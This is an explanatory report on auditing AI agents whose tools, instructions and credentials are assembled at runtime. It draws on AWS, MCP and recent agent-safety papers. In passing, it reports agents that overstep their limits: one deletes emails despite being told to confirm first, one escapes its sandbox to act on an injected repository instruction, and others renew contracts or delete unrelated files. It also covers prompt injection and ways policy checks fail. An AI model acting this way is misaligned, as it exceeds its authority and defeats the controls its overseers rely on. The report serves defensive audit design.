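# Auditing AI agents that are configured at runtime: what to log for each invocation

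## How an AI agent is put together, and when

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and act on the results. It might search a company's documents or file an expense claim. Auditing an agent means establishing afterwards what it did and whether it had permission, usually because something has gone wrong. If the agent has one fixed configuration, an auditor can look up its instructions and tools in an approved file. Some agents have no such file because software assembles their instructions, tools and data sources when a request arrives, and the same combination may never occur again. An auditor of such an agent needs a record of the configuration used for that request. What belongs in the record depends on how developers build agents and when each part of the agent is fixed.

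### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a database or send an email by itself, so developers surround it with a program, the harness, that does these things. The harness first assembles an input for the model: the instructions, the user's request, and a definition of each available tool, with its name, description and parameters. The model then produces either an answer for the user or a structured request to call a tool with certain arguments. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This continues until the model produces an answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or time. In *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness is now generally available*, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something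 that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

An invocation is one request to run an agent, from the input to the final result, and it may contain many model calls. The harness sends the tool definitions with each call. According to AWS's *Tools*, the two tools that AWS's harness supplies by default alone add roughly 900 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to each call. The definitions available to the model at any step are those the harness included in that step's input, and they may differ from the definitions at an earlier step.

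### The parts of a configuration

Six things make up an agent's configuration: the model, the instructions, the tools, the guardrails, the knowledge sources and the credentials.

The same instructions can lead to different behaviour in different models. AWS lets developers switch models from one request to the next, but *Configure an inline agent at runtime* recommends staying within one model family because switching between families may cause inconsistent behaviour or failures. The instructions, usually sent as a "system prompt", tell the model its task and its rules. The tools determine which actions it can request, and these can depend on what the developer leaves out as well as what they specify. In the harness that AWS now offers, every session comes with a tool that runs shell commands and another that edits files, and AWS allows all tools if the developer leaves out the field that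 restricts them.

A guardrail is a check outside the model that can block, alter or hold an input, an output or a tool call. The model's input may not contain any sign of the guardrail. A knowledge source is a document store, an index or a memory. The harness fetches text from it into the model's input, often through a filter that excludes some documents.

Credentials are the keys or roles that give the agent's tool calls access to other systems. They are easy to forget because they do not appear in the conversation, and they may not belong to the person making the request. In *Security and access controls*, AWS explains that its harness runs under a role that the customer supplies. If the calling application identifies itself with ordinary AWS keys, the tools do not receive the individual user's identity. To pass that identity on, the application has to present a signed token from an identity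 provider. Two agents with the same instructions and tools can therefore have very different access if their credentials differ.

### Agents defined in advance and agents defined in the request

In the older arrangement, as in ordinary software release, a developer creates the agent, tests it and gives it a version number, and users then call that version. AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints* describes a current example, in which every update creates an immutable version containing the complete configuration. Callers reach a version through a named endpoint. For example, an endpoint called PROD stays on version 2 until someone moves it, while the default endpoint moves to the newest version automatically.

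On November 25, 2024, AWS introduced "inline agents" in Bedrock, its service for running language models (*Announcing InlineAgents for Agents for Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). The application sends the agent's configuration with the user's message, in a request named InvokeInlineAgent, so the developer no longer has to create the agent first. AWS's *Invoke an inline agent* groups the main fields of this request by how long their values apply, and marks only the session identifier and the encryption key as unchangeable within a conversation.

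| Field | What it sets | Within one session |
|---|---|---|
| sessionId (required) | The conversation to which the request belongs | Fixed |
| customerEncryptionKeyArn | The key that encrypts the session's data | Fixed |
| foundationModel (required) | The model | Can change with each request |
| instruction (required) | The instructions | Can change with each request |
| actionGroups | The tools, in groups | Can change with each request |
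| knowledgeBases | The knowledge sources and their filters | Can change with each request |
| guardrailConfiguration | The guardrail, by identifier and version | Can change with each request |
| promptOverrideConfiguration | Replacements for AWS's default prompt templates | Can change with each request |
| inlineSessionState | Attributes, files and earlier messages | Persists through the session |
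| inputText | The user's message | New each time |

A user can hold what looks like one conversation with one assistant while the model, tools and guardrail all change between messages. The full specification, AWS's *InvokeInlineAgent*, requires only a session identifier, a model and an instruction of at least forty characters; the guardrail is optional. A request can also list collaborators, which are further inline agents with their own models, instructions, tools and guardrails, so one request may define a whole team of agents.

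A copy of the request records nearly all of an agent's configuration, but there are gaps. The request contains the full text of the instructions but only an identifier for a knowledge base, whose documents can later change. No field names a role or credential for the tools, so an auditor would have to look elsewhere for that. AWS also wraps the instructions in its own default prompt templates unless the developer overrides them, and it warns that these templates can change in the background at any time. The request can even contain instructions that have no effect, because AWS notes that the agent will not follow them if it has a single knowledge base, default prompts and no action group, and user input is disabled.

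The session expires after an idle period, which the developer can set to between one minute and one hour. AWS then deletes the session's data.

AWS has since renamed its older agent service Agents Classic and, on July 30, 2026, put it into maintenance mode. According to *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, only accounts that used inline agents in the preceding twelve months can still call them. AWS has no planned end date for those accounts, but they get no new features or newer models. It directs everyone else to the AgentCore harness, which it describes as offering equivalent short-lived agents.

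The successor keeps this idea but starts from a stored agent. AWS's *Models and instructions* sums up the design as "defaults at creation time, overrides at invocation time". A developer stores an agent with a version number, and any single call can then override parts of it without changing the stored agent. AWS's *InvokeHarness* lists the fields that override the stored defaults, which include the model, the system prompt, the tools, the list of allowed tools and the skills (bundles of instructions and scripts). This is arguably worse for an auditor than having no stored agent, because the version number appears to identify the configuration that ran. For example, a call to version 2 with a new system prompt and an extra tool runs under a configuration that version 2 does not contain.

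Even the credentials can change through the model field, which accepts extra parameters that the harness passes on unchecked. AWS warns that one of these parameters makes the software try to assume a different role before it calls the model. Whether this works depends on the permissions of the software's current role.

### Who or what chooses the parts

Runtime assembly means choosing or generating an agent's configuration when the agent is invoked or while it runs. It can follow a rule that developers wrote, or it can depend on an outside party or a model. Which of these applies determines what an investigator would need to reconstruct the configuration.

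In the simplest case, a rule determines which tools an agent can have. AWS demonstrates inline agents with a human-resources assistant, described in *Build a dynamic, role-based AI agent using Amazon Bedrock inline agents*, which HKU SPACE, a continuing-education school in Hong Kong, has reposted in full. When someone logs in, the application checks whether the person is an employee or a manager. An employee can have tools for booking holidays, submitting expenses, analysing data and looking up company policy. A manager can also have a compensation tool, which no employee should get. The application also filters the knowledge base by role, so that only managers retrieve confidential material on performance reviews and pay. In the demonstration, users tick the tools they want from the permitted list and can add or remove tools mid-session. In a real deployment, AWS expects the application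 to select the tools. An auditor can work out the permitted tools from the rule and the role that the application looked up, but would also need a record of any selection the user made.

Rules can be much more complex than a role check. Fabric Harness' *Dynamic Agents and Hooks* documents a toolkit in which the developer writes a function that the harness runs before every interaction. The function reads the agent's stored state, selects the model and tools, and returns the instructions. In the toolkit's example, an agent in its "triage" phase gets a small model and a search tool. When the stored phase changes to "implementation", it gets a larger model, a different working environment and an additional analysis tool. The agent's own tools can write to the stored state, so a tool call in one turn may determine the agent's configuration in the next. Fabric Harness keeps some things fixed whatever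 the function returns, including the policy that limits what the agent may do. To re-run such a rule, an investigator would need the version of the function in use that day and the stored state at that turn.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a second party, the operator of a tool server, supply tools to an agent. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) recounts that Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. A tool server is a program that offers tools over MCP. The harness requests the server's list of tools and places their definitions in the model's input. When the model requests one of the tools, the harness sends the server a call with the tool's name and arguments. The developer does not have to list these tools in the agent's configuration. In AWS's harness, an entry for a remote server can consist of a name and a web address.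 If the developer points to a gateway, which gathers many tools behind one address, AWS makes every tool on that gateway available. Whoever runs the server can therefore change the agent by adding a tool or rewording a description, while the agent's stored configuration stays the same.

In the current version of the protocol, dated July 28, 2026, a server's tool list no longer depends on the connection (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Each list now comes with a hint about how long a harness may keep a copy, and a harness must subscribe to notifications to learn of changes sooner (Model Context Protocol, release announcement, 2026). While the copy is valid, the tools in the model's input may therefore differ from those on the server. Lists can also differ between people. Runlayer, a company whose platform manages MCP tools for businesses, tells customers which setting to use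 in AWS's gateway when the visible tools vary by caller. An investigator who queried the server a month later would get that day's list for that day's caller, with little assurance that it matched the list that applied to the original invocation.

A model can also make this choice. AWS Labs' *Bedrock Inline Agent* describes a component of the Agent Squad framework that builds an agent for each request. The developer supplies a catalogue of action groups and knowledge bases, each with a short description. A first model, prompted to act as an agent creator, receives the catalogue and the user's request and names the entries that seem relevant. The framework then calls InvokeInlineAgent with only those entries, and the new agent does the work. In the sample output, the first model picks a code-execution tool and no knowledge base. AWS Labs presents this as a way around practical limits on catalogue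 size, since the new agent doesn't need to be given hundreds of tools.

Repeating the same request does not reliably reproduce that choice. The sample code sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0.5, so a second attempt could produce a different agent. Unless someone recorded the choice at the time, an auditor can only use a later run to guess what it might have been.

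In practice the forms mix. According to AWS, its harness first loads only a brief description of each skill, then adds the full text to the model's input when the task calls for it. The text may come from a code repository, where the developer can point to an exact revision or to a branch, whose contents change as people edit it. With a branch, the developer chooses the source, the course of the task determines whether the text enters the input, and whoever last edited the branch determines the wording.

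### An invented case

This example is invented, but its parts come from AWS's human-resources assistant. A company runs a human-resources assistant for its staff. Ines Moreau led a team there until the end of March, when she moved to a post without direct reports. On April 1 the personnel department changed her role in the staff directory from manager to employee. The assistant keeps its own copy of everyone's role, which it refreshes every night, instead of checking the directory for each request. The refresh failed on the night of April 1.

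At 9:14 the next morning, Moreau asked the assistant whether a raise she had proposed for Paul Hartog, a former team member, had gone through. The application looked up her role in its copy, found "manager", and sent an InvokeInlineAgent request with the manager's instructions, the manager's knowledge base filter and the compensation tool. The model called the tool with Hartog's name. The tool read the payroll database using the application's own credential, which works for every employee's record, and the assistant's reply included Hartog's new salary, which Moreau had no right to see.

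The only error was an out-of-date role. The rule that assigns tools to roles worked as its developers intended, and the model used a tool in its configuration for a purpose its instructions described. Moreau's session expired within the hour, and at eleven o'clock a technician restarted the refresh, which changed the copy to "employee". Three weeks later Hartog complained that a former manager knew his pay. The investigator opened the assistant with Moreau's account and found tools for holidays, expenses, data analysis and company policy.

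## Why approval before deployment is not enough

Organisations usually control risky software by reviewing it before anyone uses it. A reviewer examines the product, tests it and signs off on a version. The case against relying on this for agents assembled at runtime runs as follows:

1. A review approves a fixed object.
2. Runtime assembly produces configurations that nobody reviewed.
3. An agent's behaviour depends on the combination of its parts, so approving each part does not approve the whole.
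4. Therefore approval must attach to the rule that assembles configurations, and evidence must attach to each invocation.

The last clause is the easiest to dispute. Someone could accept everything before it and still argue that good limits on the software that assembles the agent make evidence about each invocation unnecessary.

### What a review approves

Approval before deployment suits immutable versions of an agent, because the stored configuration cannot change after the test. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, identifies two assumptions behind this practice: that engineers can specify acceptable behaviour before release, and that testing before release is a meaningful gate. The paper argues that both assumptions fail when behaviour depends at runtime on model outputs, retrieved text, tool results and memory, because no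 finite set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour under new inputs and combinations.

Strictly speaking, that is also true of a word processor, but its code stays as the reviewer saw it, while an agent's instructions and tools may change after the review. The literature also has little on how to run such systems safely. Of the 50 papers, 11 describe attacks and 12 describe defences, but only three are audits and two deal with operations.

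Reviewers can approve the rule for assembling agents instead of each finished agent, much as a bank approves a rule about who may withdraw how much instead of approving every withdrawal in advance. The assembly rule is code or text with a version number, so a reviewer can examine it and freeze it. This is harder if a model picks the tools, as in AWS Labs' framework, because the reviewer can then approve only the catalogue, the model's prompt and any limits on what the model may select.

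Approval also stops being informative if someone later changes what was approved. For a few hours on May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives an example in which a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the company admitted that someone had bypassed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

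This explanation rests on xAI's word. If it is right, a change of instructions altered a deployed system without any new model, and the approved prompt no longer showed what users were getting. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review changes, IT-Online reported. People can use the published prompts to criticise Grok's instructions, but they cannot tell from a published file which text the software used for a particular reply. The problem came to light quickly because the altered prompt served a bot that replies in public. The same change to an agent assembled for one request might affect only one private conversation.

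### How many configurations there are

Suppose a company's software can choose among 4 instruction templates, 10 optional tools, 3 guardrail settings and 3 optional knowledge sources. Each optional tool is either in or out, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of tools. The knowledge sources give 2³ = 8 sets in the same way. The total is

4 × 1,024 × 3 × 8 = 98,304 configurations.

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 98,304 configurations would need 16,384 hours, or 2,048 eight-hour days. An eleventh tool would double the work. This estimate also assumes a single model, a single set of credentials and fixed wording for every template and tool description. If the configuration can change between messages within a conversation, two messages allow about 9.7 billion ordered pairs of configurations. If a model writes the instructions, there is no finite list of configurations to review.

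These figures count possible configurations, and far fewer may occur. In AWS's demonstration human-resources assistant, according to a description reposted by HKU SPACE, an employee can choose from four tools, a manager can choose from five, and the developers defined three conversational tones. If users select their own tools, there are (16 + 32) × 3 = 144 configurations. If the application gives everyone all the tools their role permits, there are only six (two roles × three tones), and a reviewer could test them all in an afternoon. Whether runtime assembly produces unreviewed configurations therefore depends on whether more than a handful of parts vary independently.

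A company with a large catalogue could sensibly review the few dozen combinations that most of its users probably end up with. But it can only learn which combinations are common by recording them, and the rare ones would remain unreviewed. Even if there were only six configurations and the company reviewed them all, the review would not establish which one a given user received at a given time.

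### Why approving the parts does not approve the whole

A reviewer who cannot check 98,304 configurations might check the 20 parts instead. AWS recommends something similar in the post that HKU SPACE reposted. It advises developers to apply governance and access control at the tool level, which it says helps maintain security and compliance "regardless of the agent's configuration".

A small proof shows why this cannot be sufficient. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, treats an agent as a set of capabilities, together with rules under which some capabilities jointly produce others. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything the agent can reach by starting from A and applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Now take two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability f, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together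 produce f. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

The two capabilities are safe separately but unsafe together. For instance, u₁ might be reading confidential salaries, u₂ sending email outside the company, and f leaking the salaries. Spera acknowledges that his example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. He examined 900 task records from two public collections of multi-tool tasks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needed several capabilities together. Most such steps are presumably harmless, such as issuing an itinerary, which requires both a flight and a hotel. Joint dependencies are therefore common in agents' work, but the figure doesn't measure how often they are dangerous.

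Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for dangerous combinations of updates in running agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools from experience. Nobody designed the updates to cause harm. For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the same request under four configurations: the original agent, the agent with the first update, with the second, and with both. They kept a pair only if the first three runs were safe and the agent remained useful with either update alone. They counted a failure if the fourth run violated the benchmark's safety criteria and they could trace the violation in the run's record to the two updates acting together.

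They then did the same with groups of three updates, and counted only failures that appeared in none of the seven smaller configurations.

| Benchmark | Pairs that qualified | Pairs that failed | Triples that qualified | Triples that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | not tested | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

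In the paper's example, an agent has a rule that members of an authorised group can use the bank accounts it knows about. A prompt update adds Bob to the group, and a memory update adds an account. Neither update alone gives Bob access, because he needs both permission and an account to use. Together they let him into the account, even though a reviewer could reasonably have approved either one on its own.

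The percentages are poor estimates of how often this happens in practice, and Zhang and colleagues do not present them that way. They used one model, Qwen3-32B, which is far behind current models, and the failure rate differed tenfold between benchmarks. The updates also came from automated self-improvement methods, whereas the agents in this report get their parts from a catalogue or a request. Still, the mechanism in the Bob example does not depend on where the two pieces of text came from.

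Testing a whole configuration in advance can still miss failures. In the same experiments, one defence that Zhang and colleagues compared re-evaluated the entire updated agent before accepting an update, but it let through 12 of the 43 pairwise failures. They point out that such an evaluation covers only the interactions that its test runs happen to trigger.

A more recent experiment used current models and changed only the agent's memory. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each question always came with the same ten search results. The agent had either no memory of the user or one of nine short notes, such as one naming a preferred publisher. Each combination was run ten times, for a total of 3,000 trials. A note naming a preferred publisher raised the share of answers that had that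 publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. An irrelevant note saying that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect.

Hagar tested a note saying that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this note, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy claim in 54% of answers, up from 24% without it. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article under any condition. The note's effect therefore depended on the model, and a reviewer who approved the note after testing it with GPT-6 Astra would have learned little about its effect on Opus 5.5. Citing a dubious article is much less serious than misusing a tool, and Hagar did not vary the tools. But he cites earlier research which found that agents choose a tool more often if its description is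 longer or more positive, so rewording one tool's description could change how much an agent uses the others.

Two other papers reach similar conclusions by argument. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that risk comes less from single tool calls than from how tools, data flows and context combine. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to test questions are weak evidence about an agent built on it, because the agent gets different inputs and can take many more actions.

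### Could developers forbid runtime assembly?

A company could prohibit unreviewed combinations where the stakes are high. When AWS promoted inline agents, it told developers who needed "a pre-determined and tested configuration" that they could continue to use stored, versioned agents (advice reposted by HKU SPACE).

For many uses, fixed agents approved before deployment are the right choice. A payroll system with two kinds of user can have two agents, and a reviewer can test both. But a software company whose customers choose among hundreds of functions cannot maintain an agent for every combination. A single agent with every function switched on would be easier to approve but worse to run, because it would have tools that a given user does not need. AWS also argues that agents with fewer tools pick the right one more reliably. Choosing tools at runtime can therefore itself be a safety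 measure.

Choosing a version number is also not enough to lock a configuration, because callers of the AgentCore harness can override parts of the stored version. AWS says the harness checks the structure of a request but not the meaning of its prompts. The customer has to enforce the stored version itself. If it does not fully trust callers, AWS suggests that its own application remove the model and skills fields from requests or accept only approved values for them.

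Memory is harder to hold constant. According to AWS, the AgentCore harness turns it on by default, so text from a user's earlier conversations can enter the model's input without the version number changing. Hagar's results suggest that a sentence or two of such text can matter. A team can turn memory off, though this makes the product somewhat worse. If the team keeps it on, it needs evidence of what was in the agent's memory at the time of each invocation, even though everything else about the agent is held constant.

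### Limits on the software that assembles agents

Companies that keep assembling agents at runtime can restrict which configurations are allowed. In practice, approving the rule means approving these limits, because a reviewer can examine a page of limits more easily than 98,304 configurations. AWS writes on its security blog that this works at scale only if people find it easier to reason about the policies than about the agent's behaviour.

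The simplest limit is a list of every tool that an agent for a given kind of user may have, from which the assembling software can supply any subset. The limit must be set where the caller cannot change it, which rules out the list of allowed tools in AWS's harness. A gateway between the agent and its tools is a better place. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes such a gateway. A security team writes rules outside the agent's code, and the gateway checks each tool call against them. Once a team attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. But it controls only the tools behind it, which do not include the shell that comes with every session and runs inside the session's own virtual machine.

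Limits can also apply to the data that a tool queries. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that can write its own database queries. If a query is too broad, the database returns only the rows and columns that the caller's role may see. As long as the role is correct, this guards against a bad query regardless of the rest of the configuration.

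A company can prevent harmful combinations by listing parts that must never occur together. In Spera's framework, adding capabilities to an unsafe set never makes it safe again, so the company only needs to list the smallest unsafe sets and refuse any configuration that contains one. For example, if the company with 98,304 configurations forbids the external email tool whenever salary data is a knowledge source, that one rule removes a quarter of the configurations and leaves 73,728.

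Drawing up the list is the hard part. Spera proves that deciding whether a set belongs on it is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every large case. With ten tools, a computer can try all 1,024 sets, but someone must first specify which capabilities combine to produce which others, and no one has a complete account of that for a language model. A list of tool names would also miss the Bob example, where the danger came from the wording of a prompt and a memory.

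A check can block a configuration before it runs. It might compare the requested tools with the most that the user's role allows, look for forbidden combinations, and confirm that the instructions match an approved template and that a guardrail is present. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers register a function that can cancel an invocation by changing one field. The field is "false" by default, so the invocation goes ahead unless the developer has written such a function and it changes the field.

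Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that checks the agent's actions during the run. It keeps a map of parts that could interact, records which of them have become active, and tests a combination before the resulting action takes effect. The monitor cut the 43 pairwise failures to 3 while examining 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions, and it added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action left one failure but added 81 to 140 seconds per task.

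A good bound, a list of forbidden combinations and a check before each run would prevent a great deal of harm. But if harm occurred anyway, investigators would need evidence about the specific invocation. From the limits in the worked example, they could learn that the agent had one of 73,728 configurations, but not which one or what the instructions said. They also couldn't assume that the check had run just because the company had one, since someone at xAI went around its review process for prompts.

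The limits also change. A security team can rewrite a gateway's policy without changing the agent, and in the database example an administrator can at any time edit the table that matches roles to tools. An investigator who reads the current policy and table may be judging last month's invocation by the wrong rules.

A check can also give the wrong result if it receives wrong facts. In the invented case of Ines Moreau, the former manager who saw a colleague's salary, every limit described here could have been working. The compensation tool was within the limit for managers, the combination was approved, and the application listed her as a manager. Reading all of the limits afterwards would not tell the investigator which role the application had used for her that morning.

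## What it means that an agent was permitted to act

Suppose the investigator of Ines Moreau's case learns that the application treated her as a manager. The investigator still can't tell whether the assistant was permitted to read Paul Hartog's salary, because people use "permitted" in several senses. Two investigators with the same facts can reach opposite verdicts if they use the word differently.

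### Five senses of "permitted"

| Sense | Who decides | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions allowed the action | Whoever wrote the text in the model's input | States a norm |
| The harness offered the tool | The software that assembles the configuration | Constrains |
| The credentials authorised the action | The owner of the target system | Constrains |
| No guardrail or policy check stopped it | Whoever wrote the check | Constrains |
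| A person with authority approved it | The approver | States a norm, unless a check waits for the approval |

Instructions influence what a model does, often strongly, but they cannot stop a tool call. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain that a prompt makes some courses of action less likely but does not rule any out.

The choice of which tools to offer an agent limits what it can do, because the harness runs only those tools. This limit is weak if the tools include a shell, since a shell command can often do the work of a missing tool. Credentials also limit the agent, because the target system uses them to accept or refuse each call, but they usually allow more than the task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a runtime credential is not authority for a task, and a token issued for one task may still work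 during the next.

Policy checks on tool calls, such as those in AWS's gateway, also constrain the agent. In April 2026, Microsoft released an open-source example, the Agent Governance Toolkit, which allows each call, denies it or holds it for approval. The same call under the same rules always gets the same result. A code example in *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) shows that a model can be offered a tool it isn't permitted to use. A loan assistant's model receives three tools, one of which approves small loans, but the toolkit's list of allowed tools contains only the other two. If the model requests a loan approval, the check refuses it.

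"No check stopped it" can also mean that no check took place. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit denies a call if an error occurs during evaluation, but allows everything if the developer forgot to load any policies. In that case, the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed".

Requiring a person's approval constrains an agent only if software blocks the action until the person approves it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and it began deleting her emails anyway. According to ICAEW, an accountancy body, Yue had tested the agent on a dummy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost the original instruction. The approval requirement existed only as a sentence in the model's input, so no software blocked the deletions when that sentence was lost.

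### What the agent could do and what it was supposed to do

The three constraining senses combine into a simple formula. Let an action be a tool call together with its arguments, so that looking up Hartog's salary and looking up Moreau's own are different actions. At a given moment, let T be the actions that the offered tools make possible, C the actions that the target systems accept with the credentials in use, and P the actions that the policy checks let through. Then

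Could = T ∩ C ∩ P.

The formula does not include instructions, and approval affects it only through P. All three sets describe what the controls allow, whatever their designers intended, so a bug in a check makes P larger.

A different set, Should, contains the actions the agent was supposed to take, which are those within the authority that people gave it for the task. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) call this authority a grant, meaning a part of the user's authority that is delegated under stated conditions and bounded by the organisation's policy. Ideally, Could lies inside Should. Zhou and Zhang state the same requirement for policies: the credentials and checks must allow only effects that the approved policy allows.

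Could can be much larger than Should, as some invented numbers for Moreau's company show. Suppose it has 400 employees, Moreau managed eight of them, and managers may see only their own team's pay. The compensation tool accepts any employee's name, the credential works for all 400 records, and no check restricts which name is entered. While Moreau was still a manager, Could contained 400 salary lookups and Should contained eight. Once Moreau's recorded role was out of date, none of the 400 lookups belonged in Should, but 392 of them had never belonged there.

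In an example from OpenAI, every control works as designed. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount are within the payment system's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody had asked the agent to make new commitments. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient. The written policy matches that permission exactly, but the system translates it into a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would accept any message to any recipient.

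An agent may also be unable to do what it should. The failed refresh that left Moreau with a manager's tools would have withheld them from a successor appointed the same day. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), a permission checker wrongly blocked actions at rates of roughly 6%, 1% and 0% in three coding products. Such errors can change what an agent does next, even though they look harmless in an audit. Kaptein and colleagues note that a restriction may lead an agent to take a path nobody anticipated.

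### Where the senses disagree

If an agent has access to a tool that its instructions forbid and uses it anyway, it has broken a norm, but no constraint has failed. How often this happens depends heavily on the situation. When Microsoft tested agents whose only protection was safety rules in the prompt, more than a quarter of the adversarial scenarios ended in a violation. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) contains 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent can reach its objective only by leaving the scope stated in its instructions. Across eight models, adherence to the scope ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%.

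The results for ordinary coding tasks are much better than Caldwell's. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*, three products each attempted 128 tasks, and 13, 54 and 24 of those attempts ended with changes outside the scope. When the researchers added a statement of the scope to the requests, none did. The results probably differ from Caldwell's because these agents could finish their work without leaving the scope.

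It is harder to judge whether an action was permitted when the instructions don't mention it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do more than a harmless request asked for, such as deleting unrelated files, and treats this as a problem of authorisation, separate from lack of skill or outside attack. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in this benchmark, removing the sentence that stated the scope raised the rate of such actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. An auditor should not assume an action was permitted because the instructions didn't mention it, but a developer who left out the scope bears much of the responsibility.

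Two instructions can also conflict. Developers usually handle this with an instruction hierarchy. The hierarchy determines which instruction prevails when the sources have different priority (*IH-Benchmark*, 2026). For example, a system prompt normally outranks a user's message. An agent assembled at runtime may also have instructions from a template, a skill, a memory and another agent, so two ranks are not enough. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes labelling each passage with a numbered privilege level and telling the model to follow the lower number in a conflict. The labels are text in the model's input, so they clarify which instruction should prevail but don't force the model to follow it.

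*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) adds that priority applies only among instructions authorised for the operation and the time in question. An auditor would therefore first discard instructions from sources with no authority over the action, then rank the rest. If two instructions of equal rank still conflict, the first sense of "permitted" does not settle the question, and the auditor has to check what the people involved had authorised.

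This also covers retrieved documents that contain instructions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent has to send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, and a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory only helps the agent carry out a choice the user had already authorised, whereas copying in Bob would add a recipient. A document can inform the agent's decision, but it can't widen the grant unless someone with authority has allowed this in advance, for instance by letting the agent follow a manager's task list within set limits.

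*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* describes an incident, reported by OpenAI, in which a model was told to post its results only to Slack. A public code repository contained an instruction to submit results as a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The model followed that instruction, found a vulnerability in its sandbox after about an hour, and opened the pull request. The sandbox should have prevented this, and although the vulnerability made it possible, the repository's text still had no authority to permit it.

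A configuration written by another model raises a similar problem. In AWS Labs' framework, where one model picks the tools for a new agent, the choice determines T, but the authority to act comes from whoever approved the catalogue and from the user who made the request. If the first model picks a payment tool for a question about opening hours, the new agent can make payments that the user's request did not authorize. Siddique describes an approval step in which an agent declares the actions it plans, a person or a system approves the plan, and the toolkit compares each later action with it. Whether the toolkit stops unplanned actions depends on a setting. Under a "soft block", an unplanned action still goes ahead, but the agent's trust score drops and the toolkit raises an alert.

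Sub-agents should follow the same principle, since a parent agent cannot pass on authority it does not have. But if a sub-agent receives more tools or stronger credentials than its parent, the parent can do indirectly what it could not do itself. Siddique writes that sub-agents in the toolkit cannot exceed their parent's permissions. In the accompanying code, however, the parent declares that it will read a balance and transfer funds, while the sub-agent declares that it will send a notification. Sending a notification is not on the parent's list, so the rule, taken literally, should reject it.

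Sub-agents can together exceed their parent's limits even when each stays within its own. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with authority to buy one item, which delegates to two purchasing agents. Each may buy one item, so together they can buy two. Preventing this requires a shared count, and each agent must check the count and reserve its item in a single step. Otherwise, both could claim the last one.

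In Moreau's case, the lookup was permitted in four of the five senses: the instructions described the use, the harness offered the tool, the database accepted the credential, and no check blocked the call. But nobody approved the lookup itself, and Moreau no longer had the authority to request it. The instructions add little evidence of permission here because the application chose them using the same wrong role it used to choose the tool, and agreement among senses is weak evidence when they all depend on one fact.

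An agent's permission can depend entirely on one variable. In AWS's *Create Dynamic Tooling Inline Agents*, a worked example of a similar assistant, that variable holds either "basic" or "Manager" and determines whether the agent can retrieve documents on compensation. AWS has since described an alternative, reported in Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated*, in which the agent passes the user's authorisation to the systems behind it so that they can enforce it. This would have protected Hartog if the payroll database had checked Moreau's role in the staff directory, but not if it had relied on the assistant's out-of-date copy.

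### Permission that depends on earlier steps

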